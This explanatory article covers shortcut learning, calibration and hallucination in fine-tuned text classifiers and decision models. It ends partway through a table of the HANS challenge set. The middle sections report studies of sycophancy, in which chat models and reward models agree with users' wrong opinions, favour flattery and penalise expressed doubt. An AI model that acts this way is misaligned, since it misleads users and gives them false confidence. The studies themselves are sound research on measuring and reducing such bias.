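# Shortcut learning and overconfidence in fine-tuned text classifiers

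## What is a fine-tuned text classifier, and what is it said to avoid?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, and companies use them to send complaints to the right department. Since about 2018, developers have usually made classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of text (a pre-trained model) and training it further on labelled examples of a single task. The best-known starting point is BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, a language model that processes a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers) without generating any text.

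Chat models such as ChatGPT write text, and they have two well-known failings. They hallucinate, meaning they generate false or unsupported statements in the same tone as true ones. They are also prone to sycophancy, favouring what a user wants to hear over what is correct. A classifier returns only a label and a probability, so it seems to avoid both failings, but whether it does depends on how it arrives at the label.

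### From a sentence pair to a label

Researchers have often studied these classifiers on natural language inference (NLI). The classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the pair "entailment" if the premise entails the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it contradicts it, or "neutral" if it leaves it open. For example, the premise "A woman is playing a violin on a street corner" entails "A woman is making music", contradicts "The woman is asleep", and is neutral toward "The woman is hoping to earn some money".

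Suppose a BERT classifier receives the premise with the first of these hypotheses. The software splits both sentences into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the sentences. Each token then becomes a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions. The vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes into each token's vector a weighted share of the vectors of all the other tokens on both sides, so the vector for "music" comes to depend on "violin" in the other sentence. The front marker's vector is also part of this mixing, and after the last layer it serves as a summary of the pair.

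Nothing so far is specific to entailment. For that, the developer adds one small layer on top, an arrangement that Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, treats as standard for the BERT family. The layer is linear. It multiplies the summary vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$:

$$z = Wh + b$$

With three labels, $W$ has 3 × 768 entries and $b$ has three, which makes 2,307 new numbers on top of the roughly 110 million in BERT-base. The result $z$ holds one score, or logit, for each label. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, so a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

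$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits are 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction (invented figures), the softmax gives probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, here entailment, and that probability is its confidence. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. Doubling all three logits keeps the same label but raises the confidence to 99.7%.

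The values in $W$, $b$ and the encoder itself come from training. For each training example $i$, with correct label $y_i$, the training procedure takes the probability that the model currently gives to that label and computes the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all $N$ examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,\,y_i}$$

With the figures above, the loss on this one pair is about 0.05 if the correct label is entailment, 3.05 if it is neutral, and 5.05 if it is contradiction. A confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The procedure then changes every number in the model slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset. Valdes Gonzalez allowed up to four passes through the data and usually got the best validation results within the first.

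The loss formula includes only the correct label and its probability, not the reason the label is correct. If a phrase happens to occur often with the label "contradiction" in the training pairs, a model can lower its loss by relying on that phrase, just as it can by comparing the two sentences.

### Where the training pairs come from

Fine-tuning an NLI classifier takes hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, and two crowdsourced collections have supplied most of them. Stanford researchers released the first, SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus), in 2015, with about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are photograph captions. For each caption, online workers wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A group at New York University released MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), with about 433,000 pairs, in 2018.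 The procedure was much the same, but the premises came from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. Five of the ten appear only in the evaluation data, to test whether a classifier works on unfamiliar material.

Having people write sentences to fit a label is cheap and quick, but the data can then reflect the writers' habits as well as the logic. Diagnostic tests later exposed this weakness.

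### How a chat model differs

A chat model also ends in a softmax, but over many more options. It is normally a decoder, a language model trained to predict the next token, in which each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained decoders with a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens, which is an ordinary size. At each step, such a model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the software selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. An NLI classifier has three possible outputs, while a twenty-token answer from that vocabulary has about 10<sup>94</sup>. Most of these are gibberish, and a great many of the rest are fluent but false.

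The training differs too. After teaching a decoder to predict text, developers tune it on human preferences. Usually, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers, and further training pushes the chat model towards high-scoring answers. This rewards answers that people approve of, and correctness is only one reason for their approval. Ordinary fine-tuning of a classifier has no such stage. It trains the model to predict the label in the dataset, whatever the user might prefer, though the person who supplied that label may have been wrong.

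Chat models can also classify text. The user lists the labels in the prompt and asks for one, and the model writes it token by token, like any other answer.

### Why encoders are still in use

People still fine-tune BERT, even though chat models have become very capable. Weller and colleagues report that users downloaded BERT-base 90 million times in March 2025 alone from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Cost is one reason. On four standard benchmarks of sentiment and topic, Valdes Gonzalez found that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted chat models at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The chat models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, so the accuracy comparison is dated. Encoders still have other advantages. A company can run an encoder on its own machines, keep a version fixed for years, and read the logits directly, which many commercial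 chat services do not allow.

Encoders may also classify text better than decoders of the same size. Earlier comparisons used models that differed in data, size and training recipe all at once. Weller and colleagues therefore built Ettin, a family of paired encoders and decoders in six sizes. The models in each pair share their data, dimensions and recipe, but the encoder attends to tokens on both sides and learns to fill in masked tokens, while the decoder attends only to earlier tokens and learns to predict the next one. The team fine-tuned each model on MNLI. They also trained the finished decoders further on the encoder's task, a popular way to turn an existing decoder into an encoder. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, in per cent.

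| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder further trained as an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 |

Weller and colleagues report that the encoder with 400 million parameters beats the decoder with a billion, 91.3 to 89.9, and that further training does not close the gap. This comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the team ran short of computing power and trained the billion-parameter models on only a third of the data. It is fairer to compare the 150-million encoder, at 89.2, with the 400-million decoder, at 88.2, since both were trained on all the data. The encoder also wins at every equal size. On generative tasks the order reverses, with the billion-parameter decoder averaging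 59.0 against the encoder's 50.7.

It is less certain how far this result extends. A concurrent comparison by another group found that starting with the decoder's task and switching to the encoder's nearly always worked better. Weller and colleagues attribute that finding to the other group's much smaller training budget, 100 billion tokens against their own 2 trillion. A billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the table has little bearing on how an encoder would compare with the largest chat models.

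### What an accuracy score leaves open

An accuracy of 91.3% on MNLI means that the classifier correctly labeled about nine in ten test pairs, which crowd workers had written in the same way as the training pairs. The accuracy does not show how the classifier chose those labels. This section uses a customer-service desk to illustrate the few terms needed to describe what can go wrong.

Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a customer who writes "I was charged twice for my subscription", a message that should go to billing and not to technical support. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a classifier on its old messages to do this routing. In those messages, people complaining about a charge nearly always used the word "subscription", and people with technical trouble seldom did. The disputed charge makes a message a billing matter, so the word "subscription" is a spurious cue, a feature of the input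 that goes with a label in the training data but does not make the label correct.

If the fine-tuned classifier sends every message containing "subscription" to billing, it has learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and works only while the cue and the label occur together. The shortcut works very well on old messages, but it misroutes a new one that says "My subscription page won't load".

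Suppose the firm then starts selling equipment for a single payment. Customers complaining about charges begin to write "order" or "invoice", and the word "subscription" turns up in many other kinds of messages. The classifier's accuracy falls even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

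Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its chosen label, such as the 97% it might assign to "billing" for the message about the page that won't load. If a manager has set the system to forward anything above 90% without a human check, the manager won't see that message again until the customer writes a second time. The softmax function produces the figure, but nothing in its formula ties the figure to the share of such messages that the classifier gets right. Calibration is how closely the two match, and it can only be established by measurement.

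### The claim, and the company that makes it

On 14 September 2026, the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that returns numbers rather than text. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a program sends Jev a "state", which is the text or record to judge, together with one or more questions of three kinds. A Choice question asks for one option from a list, a Score question asks for a place on a scale, and a Noul question (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution) asks for the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe calls the category "System One models", after the fast, intuitive half of the mind in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision models", which has become the usual name.

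A decision model, like a BERT classifier, takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer. The developer sets a fine-tuned classifier's labels during training, while a decision model accepts a new question and new options with every request. Their inner workings can also differ. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) describes a Microsoft competitor to Jev that starts from Qwen3.5-9B, a generative model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters. Microsoft trained it further for what *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) calls single-pass scoring. Its successor, Decision-1.1, is built on Google's generative model Gemma 4. *微软新模型底座是阿里Qwen，超六成决策模型都基于Qwen开发* (董), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that 84 of 129 open decision models derive from Qwen, but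 gives no source for the count. TypeSafe claims that Jev has a new architecture. Evidence about fine-tuned encoders therefore doesn't automatically apply to decision models, or vice versa.

In the launch post *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". Almeida's reason is that generated text can be anything, including hallucinations, whereas Jev can return only answers that the user defined in advance.

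The second claim concerns training. Almeida, who worked at OpenAI on the instruction-following methods that led to ChatGPT, now holds that those methods had the wrong target for software. In a conference talk summarised by Hahnekamp (2026) in *Quantized AI 26/08*, Almeida argued that training language models to please people does not necessarily make them reliable for automation, where a decision has to be correct whether or not anyone likes it. TypeSafe says it trains Jev for calibrated probabilities instead. According to the launch post, a model that succeeds at a task 95% of the time cannot automate it if it gives no sign of when it is failing.

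Both claims come from a vendor describing its own product, and neither argument depends on anything specific to Jev. A BERT classifier also chooses from a fixed list of answers and usually hasn't been tuned to please people. If those two properties are enough to prevent the failures of chat models, fine-tuned classifiers have been protected since 2018, and researchers have been testing them ever since.

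## Can a model that only chooses labels hallucinate or please its user?

TypeSafe's argument that Jev cannot hallucinate applies equally to a fine-tuned BERT. Hallucination requires a generated statement, and a classifier only picks a label from a fixed list.

A model that only chooses labels cannot make up text, so it avoids one kind of hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible but wrong title, and the answers named three different universities. A classifier that sorts dissertations by subject cannot invent a title, a court case or a citation, because none of its labels contains one.

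A label chosen from a fixed list can still be wrong. The same team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, to give Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The paper counts these answers as hallucinations, even though the format allowed only 366 possible dates. A classifier with those 366 dates as its labels could also return 15 June, and the date would be just as wrong if we called the error a misclassification.

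### When no label fits, and when the wrong one does

Suppose the customer-service classifier has two labels, "billing" and "technical support", and a customer writes "Please delete all the data you hold about me". Neither label is correct, but the softmax still divides 100% between them, so one must get at least half and can easily get much more. If the logits are −3 for billing and −6 for technical support, billing gets 95%, the same as with logits of 6 and 3, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. It therefore discards how low both logits are, which might have indicated that neither label fits.

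Adding a third label, "other", helps only if the training data include messages like those the classifier later receives. Kalai and colleagues argue that chat models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A classifier guesses every time unless its developer gives it a way to decline to answer.

The other case is a fact-checking classifier, which receives a claim and a piece of evidence and returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". This is natural language inference with different label names. Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1932, the evidence is a newspaper report of its opening in 1937, and the classifier returns "supported" with 96% confidence. Although the classifier has written no text, the label and the claim together amount to the false statement that the report shows the bridge opened in 1932. This statement contradicts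 the supplied evidence, which in a chat model would count as an "intrinsic" hallucination.

If a website shows a wrong "supported" label as a "Verified" badge, its readers end up with the same false belief that a chat model could have given them. Somebody else made up the falsehood, and the classifier labeled it as supported. This makes the errors easier to study, because a developer can count how often each label is wrong. They can still do harm, for example when a company uses the classifier to check a chat model's answers and a wrong "supported" label lets a hallucination through.

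### Judging and generating

Kalai and colleagues connect the two kinds of error with an inequality. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. A base model (a language model after pre-training and before further tuning) gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in $E$.

They then use the same model as a classifier, on a task called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. The model accepts a text as valid if $\hat p(x)$ exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. The share of items it misjudges is err<sub>iiv</sub>. The result is

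$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that single threshold as the difference between the total probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ assign to the accepted texts.

The inequality holds for any base model if the training distribution contains no errors. It gives a useful bound only when both subtracted terms are small. The first is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second is usually small after pre-training with the cross-entropy loss, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

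The proof starts with the errors that the model accepts. Each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is no larger than the total probability the model gives them. The share of valid texts it rejects is the probability that $p$ gives to rejected texts, which exceeds the model's own probability for them by at most $\delta$. The model's probability for rejected texts is split between errors and valid texts, and the valid texts get at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ in total. The two shares add up to 2 err<sub>iiv</sub>, which is therefore at most err + $|V|/|E|$ + $\delta$.

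A second version of the inequality covers prompts. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates in an ordinary year. If a model misjudged 20% of such items and $\delta$ were 1% (invented figures), it would generate wrong dates at least 38% of the time.

The inequality implies that a model that is bad at telling valid statements from invalid ones must generate many errors. It does not imply that a model that is good at this will generate few, because when err<sub>iiv</sub> is zero, the right-hand side is zero or negative, which rules nothing out. It also gives no assurance about a fact-checking BERT, since the classifier in the theorem is the generator itself with a threshold applied, and its invalid examples are random errors, not the claims people submit for checking. Generation is the harder task in this setting, but the paper traces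 hallucination to misclassification, so it is an odd basis for the view that classifiers are safe from hallucination.

One cause of misjudgment is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already derived a lower bound on hallucination for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. A classifier that compares two given sentences is less exposed to this problem because it seldom needs to recall such facts. But Kalai and colleagues also list distribution shift and models unsuited to their task among the causes, and both can affect any classifier.

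They even prove a bound for closed lists. If every prompt has exactly one correct answer among at least $C$ choices, then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

where opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of the same family can reach with any threshold. Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and then do the same for a sentence that begins with "He". In both sentences the last two words are "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart. It is wrong at least half the time, with only two answers to choose from.

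The softmax of an NLI classifier is also a probability distribution over a fixed list, so the bound applies to it too, with a factor of 4/3 for three labels. Here err is the average probability given to wrong labels, not the share of examples where the top label is wrong. Limiting the model to a short list of answers does not help if it cannot represent the distinction it has to make.

### Following an opinion without seeking approval

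The argument about pleasing users starts from the correct observation that ordinary fine-tuning has no preference stage and so does not reward a classifier simply for agreeing with users.

However, the user's opinion may be part of the input. If customers write "I think this is a billing problem" and are usually right, a classifier can lower its loss by choosing the label they suggest. It then also chooses that label when a customer is wrong, which looks to the customer just like sycophancy.

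Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, deliberately created this situation in a task that involved grading solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. They chose 3,200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and kept 1,300 for testing. At the end of each solution they added one of three sentences: "I think this solution is correct", "I think this solution is incorrect" or "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct".

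In the training data, the opinion "incorrect" came with 95% of the incorrect solutions but only 5% of the correct ones. The other two sentences shared the rest of each group. The opinion was therefore a strong cue. In the main test, the team reversed the pattern, so that 95% of the correct solutions came with "incorrect".

The mathematics shows why a model would follow the opinion with no reward for agreement. Suppose that, among solutions with the same label, the opinion is unrelated to the solution's content. Matton and colleagues show that a model fitted perfectly to the training data then combines the two as follows:

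$$\text{odds of "correct"} = \text{odds from the content} \times \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

For the opinion "incorrect", the fraction is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If a solution's content alone gives it an 80% chance of being correct, its odds are 4 to 1. Adding the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" cuts the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. Adding "I think this solution is correct" multiplies the original odds by 19, for a probability of 99%. These probabilities are right on the training data and become wrong only when opinions and labels are no longer correlated in the same way.

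The team measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect model gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a model that ranks everything backwards gets 0. The table gives averages over six models. "Unrelated" means that whether the opinion was "incorrect" gave no information about the label.

| Training | Opinion as in training | Opinion unrelated | Opinion reversed |
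|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Opinion cue, loss on all tokens | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Opinion cue, loss on the label only | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Balanced opinions, loss on the label only | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |

When the loss was computed on all tokens, accuracy on the reversed test was 6%. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, rose from 0.011 to 0.894. A developer who tested the model only on data like the training data would have judged it an excellent grader with almost perfect calibration.

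The first row shows that the released models already followed the opinion before the team fine-tuned them, so this dependence did not come entirely from fine-tuning. In the last row, where the opinions carried no information about the labels, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the dependence, which is evidence in favour of label training. The reversed test is also extreme, since few real users are wrong 95% of the time. When the team weakened the cue from 95% to 75% and trained on the label only, the reversed score was 0.585.

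Their correction needs no retraining. For each input, a program writes one version with each of the three opinions, runs the model on all three and averages the probabilities. The model receives the same three versions whichever opinion the user gave, so an average with equal weights cannot depend on that opinion. A variant called Select-CTTA uses three checks on unlabelled data to choose between equal weights and weights based on the probability the model assigns to each version. For models trained on all tokens, it raised the AUROC on the reversed test from 0.062 to 0.725 and cut the ECE to 0.152. For those trained on the label only, the AUROC reached 0.676, well below the 0.791 from balanced training. With three opinions, the method also triples the computation, and somebody has to know the cue in advance.

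All six models were instruction-tuned decoders from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The team used them as classifiers by applying a softmax to the logits of two answer letters. A BERT classifier minimises the same kind of loss, so its training also rewards using the cue, but this experiment did not measure how much an encoder would rely on it.

### Reward models are classifiers trained on approval

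Some fine-tuned models do learn directly from approval, namely the reward models that developers use to train chat models. A reward model is usually a pre-trained model with a linear layer on top that returns a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. From the scores of two answers, the usual formula gives the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

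A reward model applies a softmax over two options, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) accordingly puts reward models and encoder classifiers in the same broad class of fast decision models. A reward model can learn shortcuts like any other classifier, and these can spread to the chat model trained with it.

The classic study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A simple regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and no single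 feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) later tested the reward models themselves. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible, then tested four reward models and three chat models acting as judges. These models preferred answers formatted as lists in 89.5% of cases and wordier answers in 60.1%, and across all five features they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs on list format, so people largely share that preference, but in more than half on jargon and vagueness. The reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, whereas the chat models chose the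 flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models, including one built on DeBERTa, an encoder descended from BERT. To test whether the models favoured agreement with the user, they kept only the questions on which a model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. They then added a user's suggestion and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer. The ideal figures would be 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for right ones.

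| Reward model | Favours user's wrong answer | Favours user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The encoder does worst, but its low figure for right answers suggests that this is partly because any remark from the user disturbs its ranking, and not only because it leans towards agreement. It is also the oldest of the five models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from those of age and training data. The comparison does show that a user's mistaken opinion can sway an encoder on questions it otherwise gets right.

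Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in the models' internal vectors that corresponded to agreement with the user. This reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but always with drawbacks, such as less agreement with right ones. Users are often right, so agreement is some evidence of a good answer.

Length bias was easier to correct, though some developers had overcorrected it. The team compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of about 170 words, and with correct answers padded to about 480. The DeBERTa model could not tell right from wrong at normal length but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove this bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. All five models also gave lower scores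 to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chat model on such scores would therefore encourage it to sound certain.

### How a reward model's bias reaches the chat model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a reward model's bias passes on. Training aims for a high reward while keeping the chat model close to its starting point, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal solution is

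$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, agreeing answers all score one point more than correcting answers, and $\beta$ is 1 (invented figures). The odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, and the rate goes from 30% to 54%. If correcting answers score one point more, it drops to 14%. With weak training pressure, what matters is which group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the average.

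To measure how common such a bias is, the team took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had a chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per question grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

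Two more recent studies suggest that approval is only part of the explanation for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reanalysed the human choices in three preference datasets. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. When users made unsound moral claims, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the answer they like, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries.

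In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, because a reward that favours agreement on a minority of questions and correction on the rest can produce a small or even negative overall change. The three models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the study does not measure how much sycophancy a biased reward model would add.

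Its other finding is that, before any preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have afterwards. By then, each model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss, just as a classifier learns to reproduce labels. Leaving out preference training therefore removes one source of sycophancy, but probably not the main one.

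## What do diagnostic inference tests show that classifiers have learned?

An NLI classifier has to compare a premise with a hypothesis, so a simple test is to hide the premise. The hypothesis "The woman is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others, and nothing in it reveals which. On SNLI and MNLI, the two large crowdsourced datasets, the three labels are almost equally common, so always guessing the most frequent one is right about 35% of the time. A classifier that cannot see the premise should do little better.

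Two groups ran this test in 2018, shortly before BERT appeared. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that considers only which words and word pairs a text contains. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a recurrent neural network, then a common design for the task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) repeated the test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder. All three models were trained and tested on hypotheses alone. Their accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

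| Model | SNLI | MNLI, same genres as in training | MNLI, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| ELECTRA-Small (Román Jaimes) | 61.6 | – | – |

ELECTRA-Small reached 89.4% on SNLI when given the premise. Román Jaimes argues that this score should be compared with a baseline of 61.6%, because a model can reach that baseline without any inference.

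Poliak and colleagues tested a network on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always predicting the most frequent label. The relative gain was largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. On three of the five datasets in which people judged existing pairs, the network predicted the most frequent label every time.

A classifier can also score high without the premise because it has learned what words mean, rather than a quirk of the dataset. On one of the ten datasets, the network scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw the premise. Many of the hypotheses in that dataset resemble "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows the words can judge without further information. Distinguishing such knowledge from a quirk of the dataset requires looking at the sentences.

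### How the telltale words got there

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in the hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the probability of finding word $w$ together with label $c$, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. A positive value means the word and label occur together more often than expected by chance. The team added 100 to every count to prevent rare words from ranking highest by chance.

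Negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, as were "sleeping" and "cat" in SNLI. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to contain modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", or the word "because". Román Jaimes counted word pairs in the SNLI training data and found "nobody is" 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurred 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions.

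The crowd workers had found quick ways to turn a photograph caption into a hypothesis for each label. For a false statement, they could say that the people were asleep, which contradicts any other activity. Many of the photographs showed dogs, so they could also change the dog into a cat. For a true statement, they could replace "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a statement that might be true, they added a reason or purpose that the caption did not mention.

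The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their worked example had two dogs running through a field as its premise. The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one had some puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts, meaning spurious cues that come from how a dataset's writers or labellers worked. Even the most predictive words are infrequent, so each one helps with few examples, but together the cues are enough to predict the label of about two thirds of SNLI.

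Sentence length is another artifact. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, probably because workers often made a true sentence by deleting words from the caption. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, but in only 0.2% of other pairs.

### Whether full classifiers use these cues

The hypothesis-only scores describe the datasets, and a classifier that sees both sentences could still ignore the telltale words. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. The "easy" part held the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and the "hard" part held the rest. They tested three of the best inference models of the time, all older than BERT. The strongest scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI the figures were 87.6%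 and 64.1%.

The gap suggests that the models relied on the artifacts, although the hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons too. Their scores on the hard pairs also show that the models used more than these artifacts, because the hard pairs are the ones fastText got wrong.

Newer models have narrowed this gap. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including several encoders. The best result on the hard part of SNLI was 85.5%, 6.6 points below the same model's ordinary score. The best result on the hard part of MNLI was 88.4%, only 3 points below. Hypothesis artifacts are therefore a much smaller problem for a good modern classifier than they were in 2018.

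### HANS: sentences made to break a rule

A test that hides the premise cannot detect a cue that involves both sentences. Word overlap is such a cue, and a model that labelled every high-overlap pair as entailment would usually be right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether classifiers do this. A challenge set is a test set on which a model that uses a particular shortcut must fail, and HANS targets three shortcuts.

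| Heuristic | Rule | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
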